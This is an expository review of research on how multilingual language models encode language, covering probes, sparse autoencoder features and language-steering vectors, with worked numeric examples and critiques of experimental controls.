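Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) argued in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization* that multilingual BERT represents languages separately. They gave it 15,000 examples in 28 languages and found that its summary vectors for translations of the same text became less similar through most of its layers. A family tree built from these similarities was close to the one linguists draw, although English was mostly grouped with the Romance languages.

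The tokenizer may explain part of that tree. Singh and colleagues built a second tree by counting the tokens that languages share, and it almost exactly matched the one from the model's early layers. A tree based on shared characters instead grouped all the Latin-script languages together. But shared tokens can't explain everything. Early layers often separated Kazakh from Turkish, Uzbek and Azerbaijani, probably because it uses Cyrillic, but from the sixth layer on, the model grouped all four together.

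These two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Singh and colleagues used a similarity measure that ignores constant shifts, so it would not count the average difference that Pires and colleagues added as dissimilarity. The arrangement of sentences relative to one another within each language changed with depth. The importance of shared tokens is still disputed. *When is BERT Multilingual?* cites one study that found them vital for transferring a skill between languages and another, by K and colleagues, that found they were not. K and colleagues did find that word pieces worked significantly better than single characters or whole words.

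Libovický and colleagues tested the idea that sentence vectors have a language part by subtracting each language's average vector from the vectors of its sentences. Averaged over 30 language pairs, including English and French, the share of translations found rose from 77.6% to 83.8% in multilingual BERT and from 88.3% to 92.3% in XLM-R, a later encoder trained on more text. Removing the average therefore seems to make meaning easier to compare. It also lowered the accuracy of the language probe from 96.0% to 85.3%.

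The remaining 85.3% is surprisingly high. If two languages are equally common in the training data, the first step in training a linear probe from w = 0 is proportional to

(average French vector) − (average English vector)

When this difference is zero, w = 0 is already the best solution under the usual training rule, and the probe does no better than chance. The same is true for 73 languages, so a probe on perfectly centred vectors should have scored about 1.4%. The actual probe may have scored higher because the averages that Libovický and colleagues subtracted didn't exactly match those of the vectors it was trained on, and a probe with 768 numbers to work with can use small remainders. When they tried an older type of word vector in 44 languages, accuracy did fall to chance, from 99.5% to 2.3%.

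So an ordinary linear probe can learn a language only through a difference between averages, which is the language vector. Anything that is more common in one language's text can contribute to it:

average French − average English = language + Σ (French share − English share) × effect of each property

If 12% of the French sentences and 8% of the English ones were about football, the difference between the average French and English vectors would contain 4% of what football adds to a vector. Articles, accents and other features of nearly every French sentence would contribute far more. Using translated sentences removes football's contribution but leaves the contribution of these features.

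Libovický and colleagues also suspect that probes detect common grammatical words. They trained multilingual BERT further to make the language harder for a classifier to identify. This lowered a probe's accuracy on the model's summary vector from 93.5% to 79.6%, but accuracy on the average of all token vectors fell only from 96.0% to 95.1%. The clues to the language seem to be spread over the whole sentence, as words like "le" and "de" are.

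Subtracting each language's average is now a standard baseline. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on search across languages, compares its own method with this baseline and with a 2021 method that removes several main directions per language instead of one average. The goal is to stop language from influencing which documents a search returns, so it doesn't matter much whether the removed part represents French itself or a collection of French words.

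### How far languages differ after subtraction

*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) describes the whole region that each of 88 languages occupies in XLM-R, using the language's average vector and the directions in which its vectors vary most. Describing the median language's region took 335 of the model's 768 dimensions.

They then forced one language's vectors into another's region, which made the model much worse at predicting text. When they first moved the second region to centre it on the first language's average, the damage in the middle layers was only moderate. By another measure, the centred regions in layers six to eleven typically differed by no more than a rotation of five degrees. Languages therefore differ mostly in where their regions are centred, which supports the idea that a language part is added to a common space.

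Chang and colleagues found that the language part of a model's vectors includes information about vocabulary. When they moved vectors from one language's average to another's, the model predicted more words of the second language. Along the axes that best separate the languages, vectors clustered by language family in the middle layers but more by script in the early layers and the last layer. They used ordinary web text rather than translations, and they think these axes probably also contain differences in topic.

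### One direction in newer models

Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, found a similar separation in two small text generators, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. They ran 50 sets of translated sentences through each model and collected the internal vectors of the tokens at every layer. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction v along which the vectors vary most:

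v = the unit vector that maximises Σ (v·(h − average h))²

The method doesn't use language labels. The researchers reasoned that translations have the same content, so language should be the largest remaining source of variation. They trained a classifier on this single coordinate in the last layer:

| Languages | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| English and Spanish | 0.96 | 0.96 |
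| English and Russian | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| English and Hindi | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A classifier that uses only one number can't memorise much, so this result avoids the main worry behind control tasks. The classifier could still be detecting spelling, though, and the paper has no text-only baseline to check this. The difference is also easy to find in the last layer, because any model that can continue a Spanish text has to favour Spanish tokens there.

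Spanish has the lowest accuracy in both models. Goncharov and colleagues attribute this to its closer relationship with English. But Spanish is also the only one of the four languages that uses the Latin alphabet, so tokens shared with English could also lower the accuracy. The gap is also larger than it looks. If the coordinates in each language follow a bell curve, an accuracy of 0.96 means that the centres of the two languages are 3.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 4.7 for an accuracy of 0.99. The paper doesn't include French, but under either explanation, its accuracy would probably be close to that of Spanish.

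The Hindi result in Qwen illustrates how little a probe's accuracy shows about what it detects. The method gave a coordinate that separated English from Hindi with an accuracy of 0.98. But when the researchers used the direction to change the model's output, the best setting had the opposite sign from all the others. They concluded that the direction of greatest variation was something they hadn't identified, rather than language.

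### Features for French

Sparse autoencoder features allow a closer look because researchers can check what each one responds to. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 for features tied to one of ten languages. They scored each feature by its average activity in one language minus its average activity in the other nine. For most languages, one feature scored much higher than the rest.

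An experiment on Gemma 2 2B kept nouns the same and changed the text before them. French nouns activated the French feature strongly when they stood alone. After the start of a Spanish sentence, the same nouns activated it much less and activated the Spanish feature more. The nouns' spelling hadn't changed, so these features can't depend only on the spelling of the current token. They behave more like a running estimate of which language the text is in. That estimate could still come from the spelling of the earlier words. The experiment also used only five simple sentences per language.

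Deng and colleagues also removed the top two French features from the model's internal vectors. Predictions of French text worsened most, predictions of Spanish got noticeably worse in some layers, and predictions of Japanese hardly changed. In six layers, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, so it may represent something the Romance languages share, such as articles and word endings. The researchers left English out after their first analysis because it often behaves differently from other languages in these models, so the results don't directly compare English and French.

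*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports that 540 of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B are each specific to one of 15 languages, including French. To identify the language of a text, the researchers counted how often each language's features were active and chose the language with the highest count. This worked about as well as fastText. They present the result as a success, which it is if the aim is a classifier that people can interpret. But it is weak evidence that the model has a component for language, because fastText does about as well using the text alone.

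Two of the English features seem to represent more than language. A language model described one as responding to conversational phrases and fillers, and the other as responding to numbers, dates and conjunctions in formal writing. Both count as English features because they are rarely active on other languages. A probe that used them would identify English correctly but would also pick up how formal the text was.

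Other features are active across languages. The same paper cites work by Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) on features for abstract grammatical concepts that several languages share. A plural feature that was equally active on "houses" and "maisons" would not help a language probe. In Llama 3.2 1B, features shared by at least nine languages were most common in the early and middle layers, while features for a single language were most common in the middle and late layers. This pattern would fit a model that processes language-specific information mainly when selecting output words, although the selection method would also pick up features for common French words.

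### Are word pairs better than probes?

An invented example illustrates Park and colleagues' point that a probe could use maleness as a sign of French, while word pairs could not. Suppose a passage's vector has two axes. The language axis is centred on 1 for French and −1 for English, with a variance of 1, and the gender axis is 1 for men and −1 for women. If 70% of the French passages and half of the English ones are about men, the French and English averages differ by 2 on the language axis and 0.4 on the gender axis.

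Linear discriminant analysis, the kind of probe Chang and colleagues used to find their language axes, divides each difference by the variance within the languages. This gives a direction of about (2, 0.43), which is 12° from the pure language direction. Word pairs that keep gender fixed would give (2, 0), which is exactly the language direction.

But the word-pair direction has errors of its own. If ten of the 46 pairs drop a capital, as "April" and "avril" do, the earlier estimate also gave a turn of 12°. A probe trained on running text would be less affected, because months and days make up a tiny part of most texts. Which method is cleaner depends on the property:

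| Property | Differs within translation pairs? | Differs between English and French text? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text about men | No | Possibly |
| Capitals on months and days | In some pairs | Yes, but rarely matters |
| Articles and other grammatical words | Only if they are on the list | In nearly every sentence |
| Accents | In many pairs | In most sentences |
| Token frequency, in mostly English training | In nearly all pairs | Yes |

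Word pairs have a clear advantage only in the first row and perhaps the third. Neither method separates accents or frequency from language.

The two methods are also closely related mathematically. The average of the pair differences is the average French vector minus the average English one, so under the causal inner product, a word y has the score

(average French − average English)ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ(y)

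Linear discriminant analysis uses the same formula, but with the covariance within the two groups instead of over the whole vocabulary. So Park and colleagues have in effect built a probe from two lists of words. It is protected from irrelevant properties because the lists are translations of each other, not because it uses differences between vectors.

Researchers can give a probe the same protection by training it on translated sentences. Goncharov and colleagues used translated English and Spanish texts, so differences in subject matter should largely cancel. Combining translated sentences with the spelling control described above would go further than the word lists do, because it would also test whether any difference remains when the English and French spellings look equally French.

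## Does adding a language vector change the language and nothing else?

Adding a language vector can make a model answer in French almost every time, but it usually changes more than the language. In one set of experiments, steered models answered in French far more often, but many of those answers were wrong. Researchers have mostly measured language and accuracy, so they know much less about how the vector affects capitalization and word frequency.

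### Why adding a vector is a harder test than reading one

A direction contaminated by other features can still separate French passages from English ones. On axes for language, capitals and frequency, the earlier mean (1, −0.33, −2) has a dot product of −1 with the invented French context, (1, 0, 1), and −3 with the English one, (−1, 0, 1).

Adding the mean exposes the contamination. To move the English context to where the French one is on the language axis, we have to add it twice:

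(−1, 0, 1) + 2 × (1, −0.33, −2) = (1, −0.67, −3)

The language is now right, but the preference for common words has fallen from 1 to −3, so the model would favour rare words. Adding the pure language vector, (1, 0, 0), twice would give (1, 0, 1), which is exactly the French context.

Park and colleagues multiply a direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ before adding it. If the vocabulary has a variance of 4 along the frequency axis, as before, this changes the added vector to (1, −0.33, −0.5) and the result to (1, −0.67, 0). The multiplication reduces the side effect on frequency but doesn't eliminate it.

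They also prove that adding the right vector for a concept makes that concept more likely and leaves the odds for every causally separable concept unchanged. The proof assumes that the added vector is perpendicular to the directions of those other concepts. This assumption has to be tested for a direction made from word pairs.

### What adding a word-pair direction shows

In the steering test described earlier, Park and colleagues measured the odds of "queen" against "king" as well as "King" against "king". They used 15 openings written by ChatGPT-4, such as "Arthur was a legendary", for which LLaMA-2's top prediction was "king". Adding the French–Spanish direction left both odds roughly constant, as it should if it changes only the language.

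This test uses only English words, so it can't show whether the French–Spanish direction makes Spanish words more likely. It also doesn't cover word frequency, and French–Spanish was the language contrast least likely to affect capitals. The paper plots results from the same test for English–French but doesn't discuss them.

The 15 openings also add less evidence than they seem to, because the steering formula given earlier yields the same change in log-odds for all of them. One could compute that change from the stored vectors without running the model. Adding a vector at the last layer is therefore just another way of measuring an angle. The test becomes harder to pass only when the model has to process the altered vector through further layers or write more than one word.

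Adding a direction can also weaken the rest of the meaning. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", adding enough of the male–female direction made "woman" the most likely word, ahead of "queen". The reason is that the added vector, λ̄, raises each word's score by an amount that ignores the sentence:

new score of y = λ(x)·γ(y) + α × λ̄·γ(y)

The same could happen with French. Here are some invented scores after "Long live the", with α = 3:

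| Word | Original score | λ̄·γ(y) | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| roi (king) | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| de (of) | 6 | 2.5 | 13.5 |

The model would switch to French but write "de" instead of "roi". Park and colleagues list the most likely words only for the male–female direction, so we don't know whether "roi" would be the most likely word in LLaMA-2.

Marinov and colleagues did measure the odds of translated words. In all three of their models, adding a language direction shifted the odds the right way, and the shift grew fairly steadily with the strength of the addition. They describe adding the direction to the context vector. In that case, the softmax rule guarantees that the shift is steady and that it goes the right way for any pair with a positive projection, so the result largely repeats what the projections had already shown.

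Adding a language vector gave limited control over the language of the text the models wrote, and the effect depended heavily on tokenization and context. Most French words take several tokens, but the vectors come from single-token words, so adding one may not make the first token of a longer word more likely. The earlier text also stays in English, which can make the model return to English at the next word.

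### Building a vector from running text

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, used running text instead. They wanted to reduce language confusion, in which a model answers in a different language from the one the user wanted. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the same sentences through the model in many languages. The sentences come from FLORES-200.
2. At each layer, average the internal vectors over all the French tokens except the first in each sentence. Call the result v(French), and do the same for the other languages.
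3. Average these vectors over all languages to get c, which should represent the content of the sentences. Subtract it, so that r(French) = v(French) − c.
4. To turn an English prompt into a French answer, scale r(French) − r(English) to a chosen length and add it at every layer to every token's vector except the first.

Subtracting c makes no difference when the method switches languages, because it cancels:

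r(French) − r(English) = v(French) − v(English)

The language vector is the average French vector minus the average English one, the same formula as for word pairs. Content cancels out because the sentences are translations of each other. Subtracting c matters only when the prompt and answer are both in French, because the method then adds r(French) alone.

As with probes, translated sentences remove differences in topic but keep differences in accents, articles, apostrophes and tokenization. Using the earlier token counts for Llama 3.1, one of the models in the study, continuations (the tokens after the first in each word) make up 0.23/1.23 = 19% of English tokens and 0.70/1.70 = 41% of French ones. The vector would then contain 41% − 19% = 22% of the difference between a continuation and a first token.

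The effect of training share also remains. In a model trained mostly on English, the tokens that follow French text are rare in its training data overall, so the average French vector in the last layer probably makes rare tokens more likely.

Sterz and colleagues found some signs that languages with similar writing have similar vectors. French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese formed a group, which could reflect grammar as easily as spelling. But languages in Latin script also tended to group together, and Llama's vectors for Chinese and Japanese were close. These two languages are unrelated, but Japanese uses Chinese characters and has borrowed many Chinese words.

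### How well the vectors work

The vectors are good at changing the language. When English prompts asked for French answers, adding the vector raised the share of lines in French from 94.0% to 99.7% in Llama 3.1, from 93.4% to 95.1% in Qwen 2.5 and from 87.0% to 96.2% in Gemma 2. In Llama and Gemma, the vector alone worked better than a written request alone.

A harder test used questions in languages other than English. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it was also in the requested language:

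| Model | Lines in French, before → after | Correct answers in French, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 32.7% → 97.2% | 23.7% → 27.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 53.5% → 94.5% | 40.0% → 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 32.6% → 78.6% | 18.9% → 32.1% |

Llama's French output tripled, but its correct answers hardly increased. Dividing the second column by the first roughly estimates how often a French answer was correct, and for Llama this fell from 72% to 29%. The vector may not have caused all of this drop, because the questions Llama answered in French without it may have been easier.

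Results from a second version of the method make this explanation less likely to be complete. When a small trained component adjusted the steering, Llama's correct French answers rose to 50.0%, with about as much of the output in French. The training doesn't seem to have made Llama better at answering in general, since its accuracy when questions and answers were in the same language fell slightly, from 64.4% to 62.1%. The plain vector therefore probably made Llama get many answers wrong that it could have got right.

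Sterz and colleagues say their method preserves task performance, and it does so better than an earlier method. They also report that steering changed Llama's accuracy by at most 0.4 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, in five languages other than French. But the model only had to name the right option, so it wrote little text that could contain errors. Also, the steering strength they chose for Llama when the prompt and answer share a language was only a quarter of the strength they chose for switching languages.

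Steering seemed to harm summaries less than answers to factual questions. It raised the share of Llama's summaries of Spanish articles that were in French from 0% to 100%. Their word overlap with French reference summaries rose from 0.17 to 0.23, close to the 0.24 of unsteered Qwen, which already wrote mostly in French. A model can take a summary's content from the article in the prompt, but it has to recall the answer to a factual question, and steering may disrupt recall more easily.

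In one of the paper's examples, steering changed the meaning as well as the language. Llama was asked in German to name the star nearest to Earth and to answer in French. Without steering, it named Proxima Centauri in German. With steering, it correctly named the Sun, but in a clumsy French sentence that called it the "next nearest" star. A vector that changed only the language should have produced Proxima Centauri in French.

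Too much steering can also make a model repeat words associated with the target language, and the researchers had to rule out such settings when choosing the strength. The score formula predicts similar repetition for the last layer, because a large α gives the same few words the highest scores in any context.

### The same switch at different layers

The damage depends on where in the model researchers add the vector. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) measured this with sparse autoencoders trained on 21 languages. The researchers made a vector for each language by taking the features' average activity on that language and subtracting their average on the other 20. They then gave the model an instruction in one language, such as German, to translate an English sentence, and added the vector for a different language, such as French.

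These are the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over 20 languages including French. The last two columns compare the output with a reference translation, and higher is better:

| Layer | Output in the steered language | Wording (SpBLEU) | Meaning (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54.2% | 4.4 | 39.8 |
| 13 | 58.2% | 16.1 | 66.3 |
| 15 | 57.0% | 22.5 | 73.3 |

The language changed about equally often at all three layers, but the translations were far worse at layer 6, so a change of language doesn't show that the translation kept the meaning. The model switched languages only 24% of the time at layer 19 and almost never at layer 25.

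Without steering, Llama scored 31.2 for wording and 83.6 for meaning in the language of the instruction. According to the paper, these figures should not be compared directly with the steered ones, because the reference translations are in different languages. It is therefore uncertain how much quality is lost by steering at layer 15, though some loss is likely.

The researchers could predict in advance which layers would work best for steering. At each layer, they measured how much of the variation among the language vectors lies along a single common direction, and they chose the layers where about half of it does. In Llama, these were layers 13 to 15. The researchers argue that steering needs a layer where languages are distinct enough to switch between but still share enough structure for the model to write fluently.

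Sparse autoencoders don't guarantee a cleaner vector. Steering with a public set of autoencoders for the same Llama model hardly worked at any layer. In an example with the multilingual autoencoders, a Russian translation shortened the television show "Shark Tank" to "Tank" and dropped the year 2013. Without an unsteered translation to compare it with, we can't tell whether the vector caused these errors.

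### When the answer doesn't need to be in French

In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) used language vectors to improve accuracy. They gave a model six worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. To get the language vector, they averaged the model's internal vectors for questions and answers in that language and subtracted the average for the same material in English. They usually added this vector to the English examples, hoping the model would apply them better to the question.

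In Llama 3.1, the French vector raised accuracy on French questions in all three tasks: from 61.9% to 70.2% on school mathematics, from 71.6% to 74.6% on arithmetic word problems, and from 67.4% to 72.8% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The school mathematics gain is the largest but the least certain, because it amounts to seven questions on a test of only 84. Averaged over three random repetitions, accuracy on French mathematics rose from 66.3% to 71.0%.

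Steering had little effect on fluency. The steered answers to French questions had a perplexity 3.1% higher than the unsteered ones when the researchers scored both with the unsteered model. The average increase across 12 languages was 0.9%.

The controls are more useful for the question of what the vector contains. Kirtane and Huang also tried vectors for other languages, random vectors, and vectors built from FLORES-200 sentences instead of mathematics:

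| Vector added | French mathematics | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| Own language, from mathematics | 70.2% | 65.9% |
| Own language, from general sentences | 64.3% | 62.0% |
| Nearest language (Spanish for French) | 65.5% | 63.6% |
| Most distant language (Bengali for French) | 65.5% | 62.1% |
| Random | 64.3% | 62.4% |

The right language clearly helped, since random vectors produced less than a third of the average gain. But the vector from general sentences, which was also a difference between French and English, did no better than a random one. If both vectors represented only language, it shouldn't matter which translated texts they came from.

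The vectors therefore seem to depend on the kind of text as well as the language. A vector built from a different mathematics collection kept more of the benefit, raising the average for nine languages from 63.5% to 65.9%, while the original vector raised it to 67.9%. The kind of text may matter because the French and English versions of a mathematics problem differ in ways specific to mathematics, such as how they phrase a question about quantities.

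These experiments don't show whether the vector makes a model write French, because the reasoning in the worked examples was in English and the final answers were numbers or fixed English labels. There is no obvious reason why changing only the output language would have raised the scores, so the vector must have affected how the model used the examples or read the question.

### Changing the language and the meaning separately

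Some researchers intervene on particular components of a model instead of adding an average. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. According to a summary by the developer Simon Willison in his blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model used similar circuits, or groups of connected features, for the same prompt in each language.

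Lindsey and colleagues could also change the language of the answer separately from its meaning. This is closer to the ideal test than adding an averaged vector, because the model has to process the change and still produce the right word. If "large" becomes "grand", the language has changed but the model still gives the opposite of the word in the prompt.

The experiment supports a separation between language and meaning, but it can't distinguish French from French spelling or the frequency of French words, because "grand" differs from "large" in all three. A one-word answer also gives the model little chance to make the kind of mistake that appeared in ReCoVeR's longer answers.

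*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar division using a relative of sparse autoencoders. The models it studied represented equivalent questions similarly across languages, and intervening on a few language features in the final layers was enough to change the output language. These features are often active, which would make sense if they also responded to common words and spellings. Kirtane and Huang cite related evidence from Dumas and colleagues (2025), who copied internal vectors from one run of a model to another and found that the representation of a concept can be separated from its language.

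### Comparing word pairs with running text

Vectors from running text have changed the language of whole answers in several models, while word-pair directions have mainly shifted the probabilities of single words. The running-text vectors also include articles, common phrases and everything else that helps a model continue in French. That combination might well steer better than language alone, so the stronger effect doesn't show that these vectors isolate language better.

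The two kinds of experiment also add the vector in different places. Sterz and colleagues steered at every layer. When they steered Qwen at all layers but one, leaving out either of the first two did the most harm, and leaving out a late layer did more harm than leaving out a middle one. A word-pair direction is added at the model's last step, after all these layers, which could explain its weaker effect on text.

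Measuring the angle between the two vectors in a single model would be a more direct comparison, but neither Sterz and colleagues nor Marinov and colleagues did this. Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison in LLaMA-2, where the sentence directions described earlier had only modest cosines with the word-pair directions. The comparison makes sense only for vectors from the final layer, because earlier layers needn't use the same coordinates.

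Even a precise angle wouldn't show which vector has fewer side effects. For that, one could add each vector v to the final context vector and compute

v·(γ(terrible) − γ(bad)) / v·(γ(maison) − γ(house))

averaging the top and bottom over many pairs that played no part in building either vector. The ratio shows how far v pushes the model towards rarer English words for each unit that it pushes it towards French. Suppose that "terrible" and "bad" differ by (0, 0, −1) in the invented example. The pure language vector then has a ratio of 0, and the adjusted word-pair vector, (1, −0.33, −0.5), has a ratio of 0.5/2 = 0.25. Replacing the top with γ(King) − γ(king) would do the same for capitals.

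Another test would add the French vector while a model is already writing French. A pure language vector should then change little except to make a slip into English less likely, while one that also contained spelling and word frequency would push the text towards more accents and rarer words. Sterz and colleagues have already steered models in this setting, and the vector slightly lowered the French share of Llama's output, from 100% to 99.3% on one test and from 95.4% to 93.9% on another. They measured the language and accuracy of the answers but not the accents and rare words, which this test would count.
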